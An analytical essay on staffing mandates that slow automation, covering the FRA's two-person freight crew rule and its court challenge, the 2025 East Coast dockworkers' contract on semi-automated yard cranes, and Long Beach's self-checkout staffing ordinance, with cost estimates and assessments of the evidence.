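The FRA's first argument was that railroading had become more dangerous. Human error caused 0.95 accidents per million train miles in 2013 and 1.34 in 2022, a rise of 41 percent. Some freight trains had also grown to nearly three miles long. Judge Elizabeth Branch, who dissented, objected that the agency never connected these accidents to crew size. Her objection is strong because the largest railroads use at least two people on all their main lines, so most of the rise probably happened with two-person crews. Leaving one person alone can't have caused that part of the rise, and the second person didn't prevent it. The agency would reply that a second person becomes more valuable as people make more mistakes.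 That is plausible, but the accident figures don't show how many mistakes conductors catch.

The agency also relied on six research reports on what crews do. They describe an engineer and a conductor as a "joint cognitive system" that shares the work of noticing and remembering things, and they describe the risks from fatigue and the demands of new equipment. These are good reasons to expect a lone engineer to miss more, but none of the reports compares accident rates. The FRA had read the same six in 2019 and found them insufficient. It now said it had given them too little weight, which Branch did not consider an explanation. She also pointed out that the study cited on longer trains used data only up to 2017, and that a report cited for the uncertainty about new technology dated from 2009, so neither described anything that had changed since 2019.

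The evidence on PTC seems to me the best part of the agency's case. The FRA counted eight safety functions of a conductor that PTC doesn't perform, such as setting hand brakes. PTC covered only about 42 percent of the national network in 2024, and it sometimes fails, as it did at BNSF and Amtrak in March 2023 and at Norfolk Southern that August. It also depends on people entering the right data. A conductor who reads an instruction back to the dispatcher may notice that it makes no sense, whereas an engineer can acknowledge it on a screen by pressing a button.

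Norfolk Southern answered that it could put a second person on trains leaving PTC territory, and that workers on the ground could handle what the system couldn't. The approval process exists to assess such precautions. The FRA complained that the railroads' plans concentrated on mechanical repairs and largely ignored the conductor's role as a check on the engineer. Union Pacific, for instance, argued that expeditors would be less tired because they would go home every day, but it promised no regular shifts for the engineer left alone in the cab.

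Many commenters described accidents that a second person had prevented. A former engineer recalled that a small child on the track didn't react to the horn or bell, so the conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and got the child's attention. Others described conductors who had helped open a blocked crossing, in one case for an ambulance. These accounts show that a second person can save lives, but not how often this happens.

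Even the accidents that prompted the rule are unclear evidence for it. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster. A second person might have set more hand brakes or trusted the same faulty brake test. Later in 2013, an oil train hit a derailed grain train near Casselton, North Dakota, and the crews helped contain the fire. The FRA first cited the crews' work as a reason to require two people, then decided in 2019 that one person with a good emergency plan could have done the same.

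Nobody had a comparison of accident rates for one-person and two-person crews. The railroads wanted the FRA to collect the data before it regulated, but collecting enough would take a very long time. At the 2022 rate of 1.34 accidents per million train miles, researchers would need over 300 million train miles with each crew size to have a good chance of detecting a 20 percent difference. A short line that runs 100,000 train miles a year would have one such accident about every seven and a half years. This scarcity of data also weakens the FRA's position, because a railroad can't use accident records to prove that its one-person crew is "as safe or safer." The regulation lets railroads assess risks qualitatively, so whether they can meet that standard depends heavily on how strictly the FRA reads their assessments.

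The majority held that the FRA didn't need such data. Serious accidents are rare but can be catastrophic, and Congress had told the agency to put safety first, so the FRA could act on research, testimony and caution. The court also found that the large railroads had forfeited their broadest objection by raising it only in their reply brief. The ruling therefore establishes that the FRA acted reasonably, but not that two-person crews are safer than one-person crews.

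### The dispute over labor costs

The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mainly for alerters, paperwork and petitions. It did not include the wages of second crew members. It reasoned that railroads that already used two people would "not incur any costs", and that any that wanted to use one could apply to do so.

The railroads replied that lost labor savings were the largest cost, but the majority found no evidence for this in the record. The railroads had cited estimates for the stricter 2016 proposal, and even for that proposal the FRA had put the net cost of second crew members at only about $2 million over ten years. Branch called it absurd to require labor and then leave out its cost. She noted that the FRA's own lawyer, when questioned by the judges, had said the agency expected two-person crews to remain the general rule.

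Branch is right about the economics. A railroad that would otherwise have dropped its conductors has to keep paying them for as long as the rule prevents it, even if it might get approval some day. At $120,000 a year for each conductor, the agency's whole estimate of $6.6 million would pay for five or six conductors for ten years. If the rule delayed the removal of 1,000 conductors by one year, it would cost the railroads $120 million, 18 times that estimate.

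But the railroads didn't show that they would have removed 1,000 conductors by now. The rule costs them wages only to the extent that it stops them from automating, so their claim about cost assumes that the rule delays automation. The railroads had an incentive to overstate the cost, and the FRA had an incentive to understate it.

The rule is still in force. The usual deadline for asking the Supreme Court to hear the case passed on November 9, 2026, and no further appeal appears to have been reported, although the railroads could have obtained more time. The engineers' union, BLET, welcomed the Trump administration's defense of a rule issued under President Biden, but wants permanent protection because a later administration could repeal the rule. That possibility weakens the rule's effect on investment, because a railroad choosing equipment that will last twenty years may reasonably expect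 the mandate to end within that time.

### One-person and driverless trains elsewhere

The Indiana Rail Road, a regional railroad with about 500 miles of track, has run some trains with a single person since 1997. The large railroads cited it as a model. The Federal Railroad Administration answered that those trains carried one commodity and no hazardous materials, and that the large railroads hadn't promised to copy the Indiana Rail Road's precautions. By the calculation above, even an excellent accident record from a railroad of that size can't settle whether one-person crews are safe.

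Crews of one are common on European freight trains. A study commissioned by the Association of American Railroads from the consultants Oliver Wyman found that investment in track and technology, not crew size, accounted for Europe's lower accident rates. That may well be true, but European trains average about 40 cars, whereas many American ones have over 150. European dispatchers can also set switches remotely, so the driver seldom has to climb down. The comparison shows that a crew of one can work safely on a railroad built for it, but it is much weaker evidence that one could do so on a three-mile American train.

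Several of those countries impose conditions too. The European Union requires centralized traffic control and a device that stops the train if the driver stops responding. Germany requires a second person when that device fails. These rules resemble the FRA's conditions for small railroads more than its default of two crew members.

In Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto runs ore trains with nobody on board. The FRA's 2024 document mentions about 62 miles of track, the length of an early trial. Since 2019 the company has used driverless trains on most of its private network of roughly 1,000 miles. The trains carry one product through nearly empty country, and they no longer have to stop to change drivers, so the company saves time as well as wages. If a rule required someone to ride along, the company would keep the time savings only if that person never had to change shifts.

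No American railroad had asked to use this system by 2024. A train without any crew needs a waiver from the crew rule and possibly from other rules, and special approval for a crew of one wouldn't be enough.

### Delay, longer trains and trucks

The United States had no federal minimum before 2024, yet its largest railroads had kept two-person crews on their main lines for about thirty years, so the federal rule can't be the reason. Union contracts are part of the reason, since a railroad must renegotiate the agreements covering most conductors' jobs before it can cut those jobs. In 2014, BNSF and union leaders agreed on one-person crews for some routes, but the members voted the deal down. Some states also had their own crew laws, and positive train control (PTC) wasn't finished until 2020.

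Any delay caused by the federal rule dates from June 2024 at the earliest. By then crews of one were becoming practical, and Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern had plans that now need approval. But BNSF was still trying to get its plan through collective bargaining in 2022, so striking down the rule might have changed nothing there until the union agreed. The rule may have delayed crews of one by a year or two on some routes, or not at all so far. Small railroads offer a better test, because they can use the notice route for ordinary freight but need approval for new service with the listed materials. Researchers could compare how quickly crews of one spread in the two kinds of service, though they would have to allow for the possibility that railroads would be more careful with dangerous cargo anyway.

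The rule also encourages railroads to save labor by running longer trains, because it sets the minimum crew per train. Two trains of 100 cars need four people under the mandate, and a single train of 200 cars needs two, so combining them saves two jobs. With one-person crews, combining them would save only one. The FRA itself describes longer trains as more complex and harder to operate safely. Trains were growing long before 2024, and longer trains save on other things besides crews, so the rule didn't start the trend, but it helps preserve the incentive. The exemption for remote control could give railroads another way to save labor. The FRA is paying for research on remote-controlled switching along main lines with nobody in the cab, and if that works, railroads may be able to automate some jobs without seeking approval for a one-person crew.

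The railroads' most serious warning was that freight would move to trucks, which have more accidents for the same amount of freight. A study by the economist Mark Burton, also commissioned by the railroads' association, estimated that partly automated convoys could cut trucking costs by 29 percent, and that tens of millions of tons of freight would leave the railroads if they couldn't automate too. The FRA didn't expect its rule to have this effect, and it estimated that the final version would cost less than critics had projected from the 2022 proposal. The Eleventh Circuit noted that Burton had assumed two people on board in every case, which the rule doesn't require.

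A rough calculation suggests that a conductor adds little to the cost of moving freight on a long train. Suppose a train carries 5,000 tons of freight for 150 miles during one shift, and the conductor costs $600. That is 0.08 cents per ton-mile. If the railroad charges 5 cents per ton-mile, dropping the conductor would let it cut the price by at most 1.6 percent. A customer who would switch to trucks because they became 29 percent cheaper would probably still switch after that cut. The conductor's wage would matter even less if trucks were fully driverless.

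A conductor's cost matters much more on a short train. If a short line moves 1,000 tons for 30 miles in a shift, the same $600 adds 2 cents per ton-mile, 25 times as much, and a truck may well be able to compete for the load. But the rule mostly allows these operations to use a crew of one after simple notice. The exception is new service carrying the listed hazardous materials, and Burton's study found that many liquid chemicals and petroleum products would stay on the railroad because trucks suit them badly. The rule is therefore strictest where freight is least likely to move to the highway, either because a conductor adds little to the price or because trucks are a poor substitute. No one appears to have measured a shift to trucks since 2024. Any study would have to separate the effect of the crew rule from those of fuel prices, rail service quality and the economy, each of which could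 easily move more freight than a 1.6 percent difference in price.

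## One job per crane at American ports

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts got their staffing rule by striking, while the railroads' crew rule came from federal regulators. On October 1, 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) shut down ports from Maine to Texas in its first coastwide strike since 1977. The strike ended after three days, when the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), agreed to a 62 percent raise and both sides postponed automation talks until January. The contract they signed in March 2025 bans some machines and requires an operator for each new yard crane at busy times.

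### What the cranes do

At a container terminal, a ship-to-shore crane lifts each container off the ship. A tractor or a straddle carrier (a tall vehicle that picks up a container and carries it between its wheels) takes it to the yard. A gantry crane, which spans the stacks and moves on rails or rubber tires, then puts it in a stack, where it stays until a truck or train comes.

Semi-automation mainly affects container stacking. According to Maritime Professional's *US Port Labor Talks Resume with Spotlight on Automation*, the stacking crane can arrange containers overnight for the next day's pickups with little human involvement, but a person with a joystick still places each one on the truck. That person works in an office and can run several cranes at once, according to the Journal of Commerce (2024). A fully automated terminal also uses driverless vehicles to move containers between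 the ship and the stacks.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, compared the ten largest American container ports with ten large foreign ones as of June 2023. Its report, *Port Infrastructure* (2024), counts a port as using a type of equipment if at least one of the port's terminals has it.

| Equipment | American ports using it | Foreign ports using it | Under the 2025 contract |
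|---|---|---|---|
| Automated truck gates | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Allowed after approval |
| Automated yard cranes | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Allowed with a minimum number of operators |
| Driverless container vehicles | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Banned if no human is involved |
| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Banned |

American ports were behind foreign ones in automation before the contract existed, and people in the industry gave labor agreements as only one of the reasons. Foreign ports also handle more cargo, which spreads the cost of the equipment. One person told GAO that a terminal needs to handle at least 2.5 to 3 million TEUs (twenty-foot container equivalents) a year to recover that cost, and most American ports handle less. Many foreign ports also move a large share of their containers from one ship to another, which is simpler to automate than loading trucks.

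### What the contract bans and what it delays

USMX's *Master Contract* bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment before October 2030, and it defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction." Taken literally, that definition might exempt fifty machines supervised by one person, so for most yard cranes the minimum number of operators probably matters more than the ban.

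A separate clause prohibits remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, even though a person controls them. None of the ten largest American ports had one in 2023, so employers did not give up any cranes they were using. The clause could still prevent some from being installed by 2030.

Before buying other new technology, an employer has to notify the union and negotiate over staffing with the local branch for up to 120 days. If they fail to agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If that fails, the dispute must go to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator has to rule within 30 days after the hearing ends. A dispute that reaches a ruling therefore takes about seven months plus the hearing, unless both sides extend the deadlines. The union can delay a purchase but can't block it permanently. The delay is short for a crane that will last for decades, though it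 could matter more for software.

This procedure is much stricter than the one the ILA had when semi-automated cranes first arrived. The union's executive vice president, Dennis Daggett, complained that employers in the early 2000s only had to give 120 days' notice before they had "free rein", according to Railway Age's *Rail-Mounted Gantry Cranes at Center of Port Labor Talks Impasse*. He regretted that the union had accepted the cranes at a new terminal on the promise of thousands of jobs, because employers then treated that terminal as a model for others. By 2018 the contract already required both sides to agree on staffing before an employer introduced semi-automated equipment, according to *Reality Check* (LaRocco, 2025). The 2025 contract adds a specific staffing number to that requirement.

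### One operator per crane, some of the time

The promise of one added job per semi-automated crane comes from press accounts. Before the full agreement was public, Labor Notes reported that the promise included cranes already in place and that the new jobs in New Jersey would be in maintenance. SupplyChainBrain later described the rule as covering only new equipment. The signed text differs from both accounts. Gantry cranes already in use at the signing keep their existing staffing. For cranes deployed afterward, a terminal needs at least one operator per machine while it serves trucks and a ship at the same time. When it serves only a ship, the local parties negotiate the number of operators, and the ILA's national leadership and USMX must both approve it. The crane clause sets no minimum for other hours, such as a night of restacking. A local agreement may well add more jobs, including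 the ones in New Jersey.

The signed terms let the crane operator work remotely but require them to control the crane's vertical and horizontal movements when it loads trucks or handles cargo for a ship. Terminal operators had complained to LaRocco that the union wanted somebody paid $100,000 to $150,000 a year just to watch a crane work.

A rough calculation shows how much of the saving the minimum takes away. Suppose a yard crane runs 6,000 hours a year and a conventional crane always has one operator. With semi-automation, one operator can run four cranes. For half of those hours, the terminal serves both trucks and a ship, so the minimum applies. For the other half, the local agreement allows one operator for four cranes. The calculation counts only the basic wage, at the top rates of $39 an hour before the contract and $63 in its last year.

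| Operator cost per crane per year | At $39 an hour | At $63 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional crane | $234,000 | $378,000 |
| Semi-automated, no minimum | $58,500 | $94,500 |
| Semi-automated, with the minimum | $146,250 | $236,250 |
| Saving without the minimum | $175,500 | $283,500 |
| Saving with the minimum | $87,750 | $141,750 |

The minimum removes half the saving on operators, so it is partial parity. In the adoption condition, it adds t = $141,750 a year per crane at the final wage. The share of the saving it removes equals the share of hours in which it applies, so a terminal that always serves trucks and ships together would save nothing on operators. If conventional cranes needed two operators who relieved each other, the minimum would remove only about a fifth of the saving.

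Even without the minimum, wage savings alone would be a weak reason to buy such a crane. The Port of Virginia is paying nearly $150 million for 36 of them, or about $4.2 million each. At a saving of $283,500 a year, a crane would take almost 15 years to pay for itself, or about 29 with the minimum. It would probably pay for itself sooner in practice, because the terminal would otherwise have to buy other equipment, and one crane may replace several vehicles with drivers. But the port seems to be buying the cranes mainly to save space. They stack containers more densely, so a port with no spare land can handle more cargo, with or without the minimum.

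The contract gives terminals that automated early an advantage over later ones. A terminal with older semi-automated cranes can keep assigning several to one operator, while a competitor that installs semi-automated cranes now has to hire more people. The contract also gives early adopters a reason to keep old cranes running instead of replacing them.

Enforcement is fairly strong. If an audit finds that a terminal has introduced technology in violation of the contract, the terminal owes the local container royalty fund $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is far more than the terminal could save by breaking the staffing rule on one crane. For 36 cranes, the assumptions above give a saving of $5.1 million, so the fine alone might not deter a violation. The union can also refuse to work for a terminal that is in violation and won't admit it, and a shutdown would cost the terminal far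 more than the extra operators.

### A raise that makes automation more attractive

The top basic wage rose from $39 to $45 in October 2024, has been $54 since October 2026, and will reach $63 in October 2029. Like a higher minimum wage, this raises the cost of keeping any job that the employer can still eliminate. In the example, the raise from $39 to $63 increases the saving from automating a crane by 62 percent, but the operator minimum cuts that saving in half, to $141,750. This is about 19 percent less than the $175,500 that the employer would have saved under the old wage with no minimum.

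If the minimum applies for a share f of the crane's hours, the two changes together multiply the old saving by about 1.62 × (1 − f), so the saving shrinks only if f is above 38 percent. At a terminal where trucks and ships overlap for a quarter of the crane's hours, the saving would be about 21 percent larger at the end of the contract than before it.

Inflation reduces the real value of the raise. If prices, including the price of cranes, rise by 3 percent a year until October 2029, the real raise is about 39 percent. The threshold for f then falls from 38 to 28 percent, so the operator minimum outweighs the raise at more terminals. The raise is also a poor guide to the pay of new workers, because a longshore worker starting now earns $30 an hour and needs four qualifying years to reach the top rate. A terminal that fills its extra positions with new workers therefore pays less for them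 at first.

For jobs with no staffing minimum, the raise increases the incentive to automate. An employer that uses software to eliminate the position of a clerk earning the top rate saves 62 percent more in wages in 2030 than it would have in early 2024. The employer must still go through the approval process, where the union can bargain for staffing, but the contract doesn't guarantee any particular number of clerks in return for new technology.

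A Journal of Commerce analysis published by S&P Global estimated that the raises would add $4.95 billion to labor costs through 2030. It assumed that work hours would keep growing by 4.3 percent a year, from 47.8 million in 2023 to 64.4 million in 2030. If employers respond to the raises by automating, hours will grow more slowly and the added cost will be smaller.

### Two older bargains over machines

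In 1960, unions on the two coasts made very different deals about mechanization. On the West Coast, the union now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) agreed to the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, which let employers bring in machines and drop old rules on crew sizes and repeated handling of cargo. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and promised not to lay off fully registered longshore workers.

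An employer's share of the money did not depend on how many machines it bought, so once the agreement was in force, t was zero and the employer could keep whatever a new machine saved. Employers made use of this, and output per hour rose sharply during the 1960s. Growing cargo and early retirement softened the loss of work at first, but over the next two decades containers cut the number of longshore workers to well below its 1960 level. Containers came to the West Coast before the agreement, when the shipping line Matson began sending them from California to Hawaii in 1958, but the agreement probably sped up the smaller changes in how crews handled loose cargo, which the old rules had blocked directly.

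On the East Coast, the ILA won a royalty on containers that people outside the union had packed or unpacked away from the pier. A board of arbitrators in New York first set the royalty in November 1960, and the present contract still reproduces its award. The rate was 35 cents a ton on conventional ships, 70 cents on partly converted ones and $1 on ships largely fitted out for containers, so it rose with the amount of work that the technology took away. Either side could later ask to change the rates by showing that containers were affecting jobs more or less than before.

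At the time, this was a weak cost-parity rule, because a carrier could avoid the royalty by having ILA members do the packing. By the usual estimate, loading loose cargo cost nearly $6 a ton in 1956, while loading the first container ship cost about 16 cents a ton. A $1 royalty left more than four-fifths of that saving. Containers went on to replace most loose cargo in New York, as they did in California, and New York's longshore employment fell steeply too. The royalty may have slowed the change slightly, but it is unlikely to have caused a long delay.

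The first royalty is still $1 a ton. Consumer prices have risen about elevenfold since 1960, so it is now worth roughly nine cents in 1960 dollars. The ILA has made up for some of this loss by adding charges. With smaller assessments, the charges come to $5.60 a ton under the current contract, compared with $5.45 after the 2018 increase on file with the Federal Maritime Commission. Two of the royalties pay workers an annual cash supplement, and most of the rest goes to health care and other benefits.

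With almost all general cargo now in containers, the royalties mostly give workers a share of the port's growth. The 2025 deal removed a limit above which employers had kept half the money. Labor Notes estimated that this could bring each worker at the busiest ports tens of thousands of dollars more a year. A longshore worker who keeps a job therefore has some reason to welcome a crane that lets the port handle more cargo, but a worker whose job the crane eliminates gets nothing from the extra cargo. The union also has some reason to welcome the crane, because it collects 10 percent of royalty payments as dues but only 0.9 percent of regular pay.

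### Fully automated terminals on the West Coast

The ILWU later made a bargain similar to the one in 1960. It accepted computerized processes in 2002. In 2008, it agreed that terminal operators could automate their machines at their own discretion, in exchange for nearly $900 million in pension and other retirement benefits, according to Forkliftaction's *Automation divides US ports*. West Coast employers have been free for eighteen years to install equipment that the East Coast contract bans.

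They have been slow to use this freedom. The first automated equipment began operating at the Port of Los Angeles in 2014, six years after the deal. The UCLA Labor Center (2023) found that three of the twelve terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach had some automation by late 2023. CBS News identifies the three as TraPac, Long Beach Container Terminal and APM's Pier 400, all fully automated.

The East Coast also has three automated terminals, out of 84 container terminals nationwide, according to *Automated Terminals in the United States*, a page from the academic textbook *Port Economics, Management and Policy*. One of them, in Virginia, opened in 2007 as the country's first. The kind of automation differs between the coasts, since the eastern terminals automate stacking but have people drive containers between the ship and the yard.

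This is the best available comparison of the two kinds of contract, and it suggests that the contract affects which machines a terminal buys more than whether it automates. But it covers only six terminals, and the western ones are in the country's largest port complex, where high volumes make expensive equipment easier to justify. Some western terminals might have automated fully, and some eastern ones only partly, whatever their contracts said.

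The ILWU has since tried to win back some of the work. The union's *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document*, dated July 2022, has a separate set of agreements for terminals with automated equipment. While the deal was still tentative, S&P Global reported that it fixed the number of mechanics who would work at these terminals. Local branches in Southern California had also wanted larger crews on certain equipment, but they had less success.

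Requiring employers to hire mechanics raises the cost of automating, as requiring crane operators does. But machines need repairs anyway, so the rule adds only the wages of mechanics the employer would not otherwise have hired. The rule secures skilled jobs for as long as the machines are in use, but it does little for displaced tractor drivers who can't retrain.

### What automation does to jobs and throughput

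GAO's evidence is the most independent, because Congress requested the work and public money funded it, but it is also the least precise. GAO looked for studies published since 2018 and for data on the effects of port automation. It found too few studies to draw broad conclusions and no usable data, so it relied on interviews. Of the 34 organizations and officials it counted as stakeholders, 25 were ports or terminal operators and only two were unions.

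Several operators said that automated gates had sharply reduced the number of gate jobs. Others had kept their gate clerks, who now check information that cameras collect. Some operators said that automated cranes increased capacity by stacking containers more densely, while others found them slower than conventional equipment. Operators agreed more about safety. One terminal had two or three injuries a month before it installed automated cranes and reported none in the months since.

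A review by Caltrans, California's transportation department, also found mixed results. Some terminals reported greater efficiency and more jobs, while others reported fewer jobs and less cargo moved.

*Labor Requirement in Conventional versus Fully Automated Terminals*, from the textbook Port Economics, Management and Policy, estimates that full automation cuts the workers needed per ship-to-shore crane by 50 to 60 percent. The conventional crew has fifteen people, eight of whom drive tractors, so about six to eight would remain. The estimate is based on assumptions about how a terminal staffs its equipment for a given amount of work, and a terminal that attracts more cargo will need more workers and equipment. Semi-automated terminals keep five to eight tractor drivers per crane. Since drivers are the largest part of the conventional crew, the East Coast's ban on fully automated equipment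 may protect more jobs than its rule on yard-crane operators.

The ILWU, the West Coast dockworkers' union, paid for a 2022 report by the Economic Roundtable, a nonprofit research group. According to SupplyChainBrain's summary, the report found that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach eliminated around 600 jobs, nearly 5 percent of about 13,000. The East Coast employers point to an unnamed terminal that nearly doubled its volume after it installed rail-mounted cranes. According to *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024), a statement USMX issued during the negotiations, the terminal's daily workforce grew from about 600 to nearly 1,200.

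Both claims could be true, because a growing terminal can add jobs overall even as machines replace some workers. But if cargo and employment both doubled, as in the employers' example, the terminal used as many workers per container as before, so the cranes don't appear to have saved labor. Extra work elsewhere may have offset savings in the yard, or the terminal might have hired even more people with conventional cranes. Nobody can tell how many of the 600 new jobs came from the cranes without knowing how much cargo the terminal could have attracted otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* says that growth or decline in trade when a port automates can outweigh the effect of automation on jobs.

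The clearest throughput figure comes from Virginia. LaRocco reports that a $452 million project that began in 2018 at Norfolk International Terminals increased capacity by 46 percent on the same land. However, capacity is what a terminal could handle rather than its actual throughput, and the $452 million paid for much more than automation.

### What ports have done since 2025

The Port of Virginia is now installing 36 more semi-automated cranes, but it ordered them in May 2023, almost two years before the contract was signed, and could not have known the staffing terms. The cranes replace a fleet of straddle carriers at the north end of Norfolk International Terminals, according to the port's *Virginia Moves Forward with Purchase of New ASCs* (2023). Because of its timing, the order doesn't show whether the operator rule discourages ports from automating.

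The order shows that a port may continue a project even when the terms become less favorable. Deliveries began in 2025, and six more cranes arrived on November 9, 2026. The Maritime Executive's *Port of Virginia North Berth Progresses with Arrival of New RTGs* (2026), a reprint of the port's own announcement, says that the project is on time and on budget and will finish in spring 2027. The original schedule had the last cranes arriving in mid-2027, so there is no sign of delay. But the port had already committed most of the money when the terms changed, and canceling would have been expensive, so the rule could still deter future buyers.

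The minimum should apply to all 36 cranes because the port is deploying them after the signing. With one operator for every four cranes, the port would need nine operators at a time. Under the minimum, it will need 36 when it is serving trucks and a ship together. Counting the operators who work there once the project is finished would be a good first test of whether the rule creates the promised jobs.

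There appear to be no public reports of later orders for semi-automated cranes on the East or Gulf Coast, or of cancellations or arbitration under the new terms. This is weak evidence of a delay, because ports buy these cranes in large batches, many years apart. Breakbulk's *Port of Virginia Beefs Up Konecranes Fleet* reports that Virginia ordered 30 in 2007, 86 in 2016 and then the latest 36. Going 21 months without an order after the signing would be normal even without the rule. In January 2026, a crane manufacturer told ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, that it was getting more requests for automation and that automating yards was "probably a five-year process." A supplier has an interest in saying so, but the timescale sounds right, so most of the purchases the contract might affect haven't happened yet.

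There is better evidence that the contract leads companies to choose automation that keeps an operator for each crane. Matt Leech, the chief executive of Ports America, a large terminal company, told a shipping conference in March 2025 that his company had already built a system to run yard cranes from an office but had never used it because of the old contract. "The new contract is very clear," he said, according to Lloyd's List (2025). "We can do it." He planned to start at some terminals almost immediately. Each crane would still have an operator, but the company would no longer lose time sending people out to the cranes at every shift change.

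The contract therefore probably sped up adoption of this technology. It settled a dispute that had made the investment risky, and an employer that already has one operator per crane meets the minimum at no extra cost. The contract also commits both sides to research on tools that help operators, such as cameras, sensors and controls that stop a container from swinging. According to an appendix, operators with these tools can stack containers with gaps of only two inches, about as precisely as an automated crane. Employers now have a good reason to buy those tools instead of ones that replace the operator. If the tools record everything the operators do, they might also make full automation easier after 2030, when the ban expires.

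Finally, the rule might push cargo to other ports. An ocean carrier told LaRocco that extra jobs would price some American exports out of the market, but the crane rule seems to cost too little to do that. Under the assumptions above, applying the rule to 36 cranes would cost Virginia an extra $5.1 million a year. If the new yard runs at its full capacity of 1.4 million TEUs (twenty-foot equivalent units), that is about $3.65 per TEU. Benefits and overtime might double that figure, but it would still be tiny compared with the cost of shipping a container across an ocean.

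Per-ton charges of $5.60 add up to $56 for a container with ten tons of cargo. The union and the employers have accepted that such sums can drive business away on short routes. In 2015, they cut the combined charge from $5.10 to 55 cents a ton for cargo between the Caribbean region and ports in Florida and along the Gulf, because the full rate made it hard for carriers that used ILA labor to compete. The reduction is still in force.

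The record cargo that Los Angeles and Long Beach each reported for September 2026 is not evidence of a shift away from the East Coast. MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions holiday goods, auto parts and equipment for AI data centers among the shipments. Researchers who wanted to show that the contract had diverted cargo would need to find shippers who could use either coast and check whether they moved west after March 2025, allowing for tariffs, freight rates and the fear of another strike. Any of these could easily matter more to a shipper than a few dollars per container for crane operators.

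## Staffing rules for self-checkout and driverless vehicles

A staffing rule at a port may take years to have a visible effect because ports order stacking cranes only once or twice a decade, but a grocery store can switch off its self-checkout machines overnight. Most of the affected stores in Long Beach, California, switched theirs off after the city set a minimum number of employees to supervise the machines. Cities and states have also considered requiring a trained person in every driverless truck or taxi, but most of those proposals have failed, so the evidence on driverless vehicles comes from where companies have chosen to operate.

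### What Long Beach requires

The Long Beach ordinance took effect on September 21, 2025 and covers grocery stores and drugstores. A store must have one employee supervising every three self-checkout stations and may not give that employee other tasks that interfere with supervising. It must also keep at least one lane open with a cashier. Customers may take no more than 15 items through self-checkout, and none that require identification or that an employee has to unlock, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

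Customers and employees enforce the ordinance by suing. The daily penalty starts at $100 per employee and rises by $100 each day to a maximum of $1,000, according to the California Employment Law Report (2025). A store that ignored a violation for 30 days would owe $25,500 per employee, plus the plaintiff's legal fees. In *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up*, city manager Modica (2025) had recommended lawsuits rather than city inspections, which would have required three to five more staff and $500,000 to $1 million.

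The council's stated purpose was to reduce theft rather than to protect cashiers' jobs, but the grocery workers' union sponsored the ordinance, and supporters of a similar state bill had argued that self-checkout reduces the need for staff. The ordinance raises the cost of using self-checkout regardless of its purpose.

Under the staffing ratio alone, stores should still save some labor with self-checkout. Suppose one cashier serves as many customers as two self-checkout stations, so six stations replace three cashiers. A store with one attendant for all six saves two jobs, and the ordinance reduces that to one by requiring a second attendant. The store has already paid for the machines, so in this example it should keep using them.

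If the item limit sends a third of self-checkout customers back to the cashiers, the six stations do the work of only two cashiers but still need two attendants, so the store saves nothing. The risk of a lawsuit then makes the machines a net loss. A staffing ratio that looks mild can therefore make automation cost as much as human labor, or more, when a city also limits what the machines may do.

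### What the stores did

All four Vons supermarkets in the city closed their self-checkout lanes within the month and posted signs blaming the ordinance, the Long Beach Post reported. In August 2026 the city surveyed managers and corporate representatives of 13 affected stores. Ten had closed self-checkout completely, and the other three had restricted it, according to Donegan (2026), in *Monday Morning Coffee*.

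This is unusually direct evidence that a staffing mandate can reverse automation. The machines were in place and working, the closures followed quickly, and the stores gave the ordinance as their reason. A chain might have closed a few lanes at first as a protest, hoping annoyed customers would complain to the council. Protest is a less likely explanation for eleven months of closures, although the chains had a reason to hold out because other cities were considering the same rule. The survey also had no comparison group. Counting self-checkout lanes at the same chains' stores in neighboring cities would show whether the chains were cutting back anyway.

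The managers complained most about the details of the rules. The 15-item limit is awkward to apply when the register counts each piece of produce separately and lists bottle deposits as extra items. Employees also kept having to go to the machines because of locked goods. These complaints support the idea that the staffing ratio was only part of the cost, but it's not possible to tell from them how many stores would have kept self-checkout under the ratio alone.

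The survey also doesn't establish that the ordinance created jobs. Several operators reported more staff around the checkouts, and union representatives said the law had lightened their members' workload, but neither group gave numbers. A store that closes six machines can move their attendant to a register and hire nobody, which leaves employment unchanged and makes customers wait longer. Managers did report longer lines, which suggests that stores haven't replaced all the lost capacity with cashiers, though no one appears to have timed the lines. The adoption condition allows only for a person or a machine doing the work, but a store can also do the work more slowly and make customers wait.

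The effect on theft is even less clear. The council's proposal cited a survey of 93 retailers in various countries, which attributed 20 to 25 percent of their losses to self-checkout. Modica found no Long Beach data that separated theft at self-checkout from other shoplifting. Police recorded 1,705 shoplifting cases in 2023 and 2,519 in 2024, a rise of 48 percent, but the count for the first part of 2025 was already 8 percent below the same period of 2024. California had also toughened its theft laws in late 2024. If shoplifting fell after September 2025, the ordinance would be only one of several possible causes. The ordinance could even have raised the recorded figure, because employees who watch the machines may notice and report more thefts.

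Some chains said they were weighing the rule in deciding whether to open more stores in the city. If they opened them elsewhere instead, the rule would redirect both jobs and machines to other cities. But the chains oppose the ordinance and have an incentive to make this threat. Several had also closed stores in Long Beach before the council acted, while Sprouts and Whole Foods had opened new ones, so a few closures or canceled plans would be weak evidence that the rule drove stores away. Shoppers who dislike the lines could also drive to another city or order online, and the survey of managers can't measure either response.

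### The laws that followed

Costa Mesa and Santa Ana, both in nearby Orange County, adopted nearly identical ordinances that took effect in April and June 2026. Rhode Island then became the first state with a staffing ratio for self-checkout. Its law starts in January 2027 and applies only to grocery stores, according to *From Long Beach to Providence* (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026), an article by two lawyers who represent employers.

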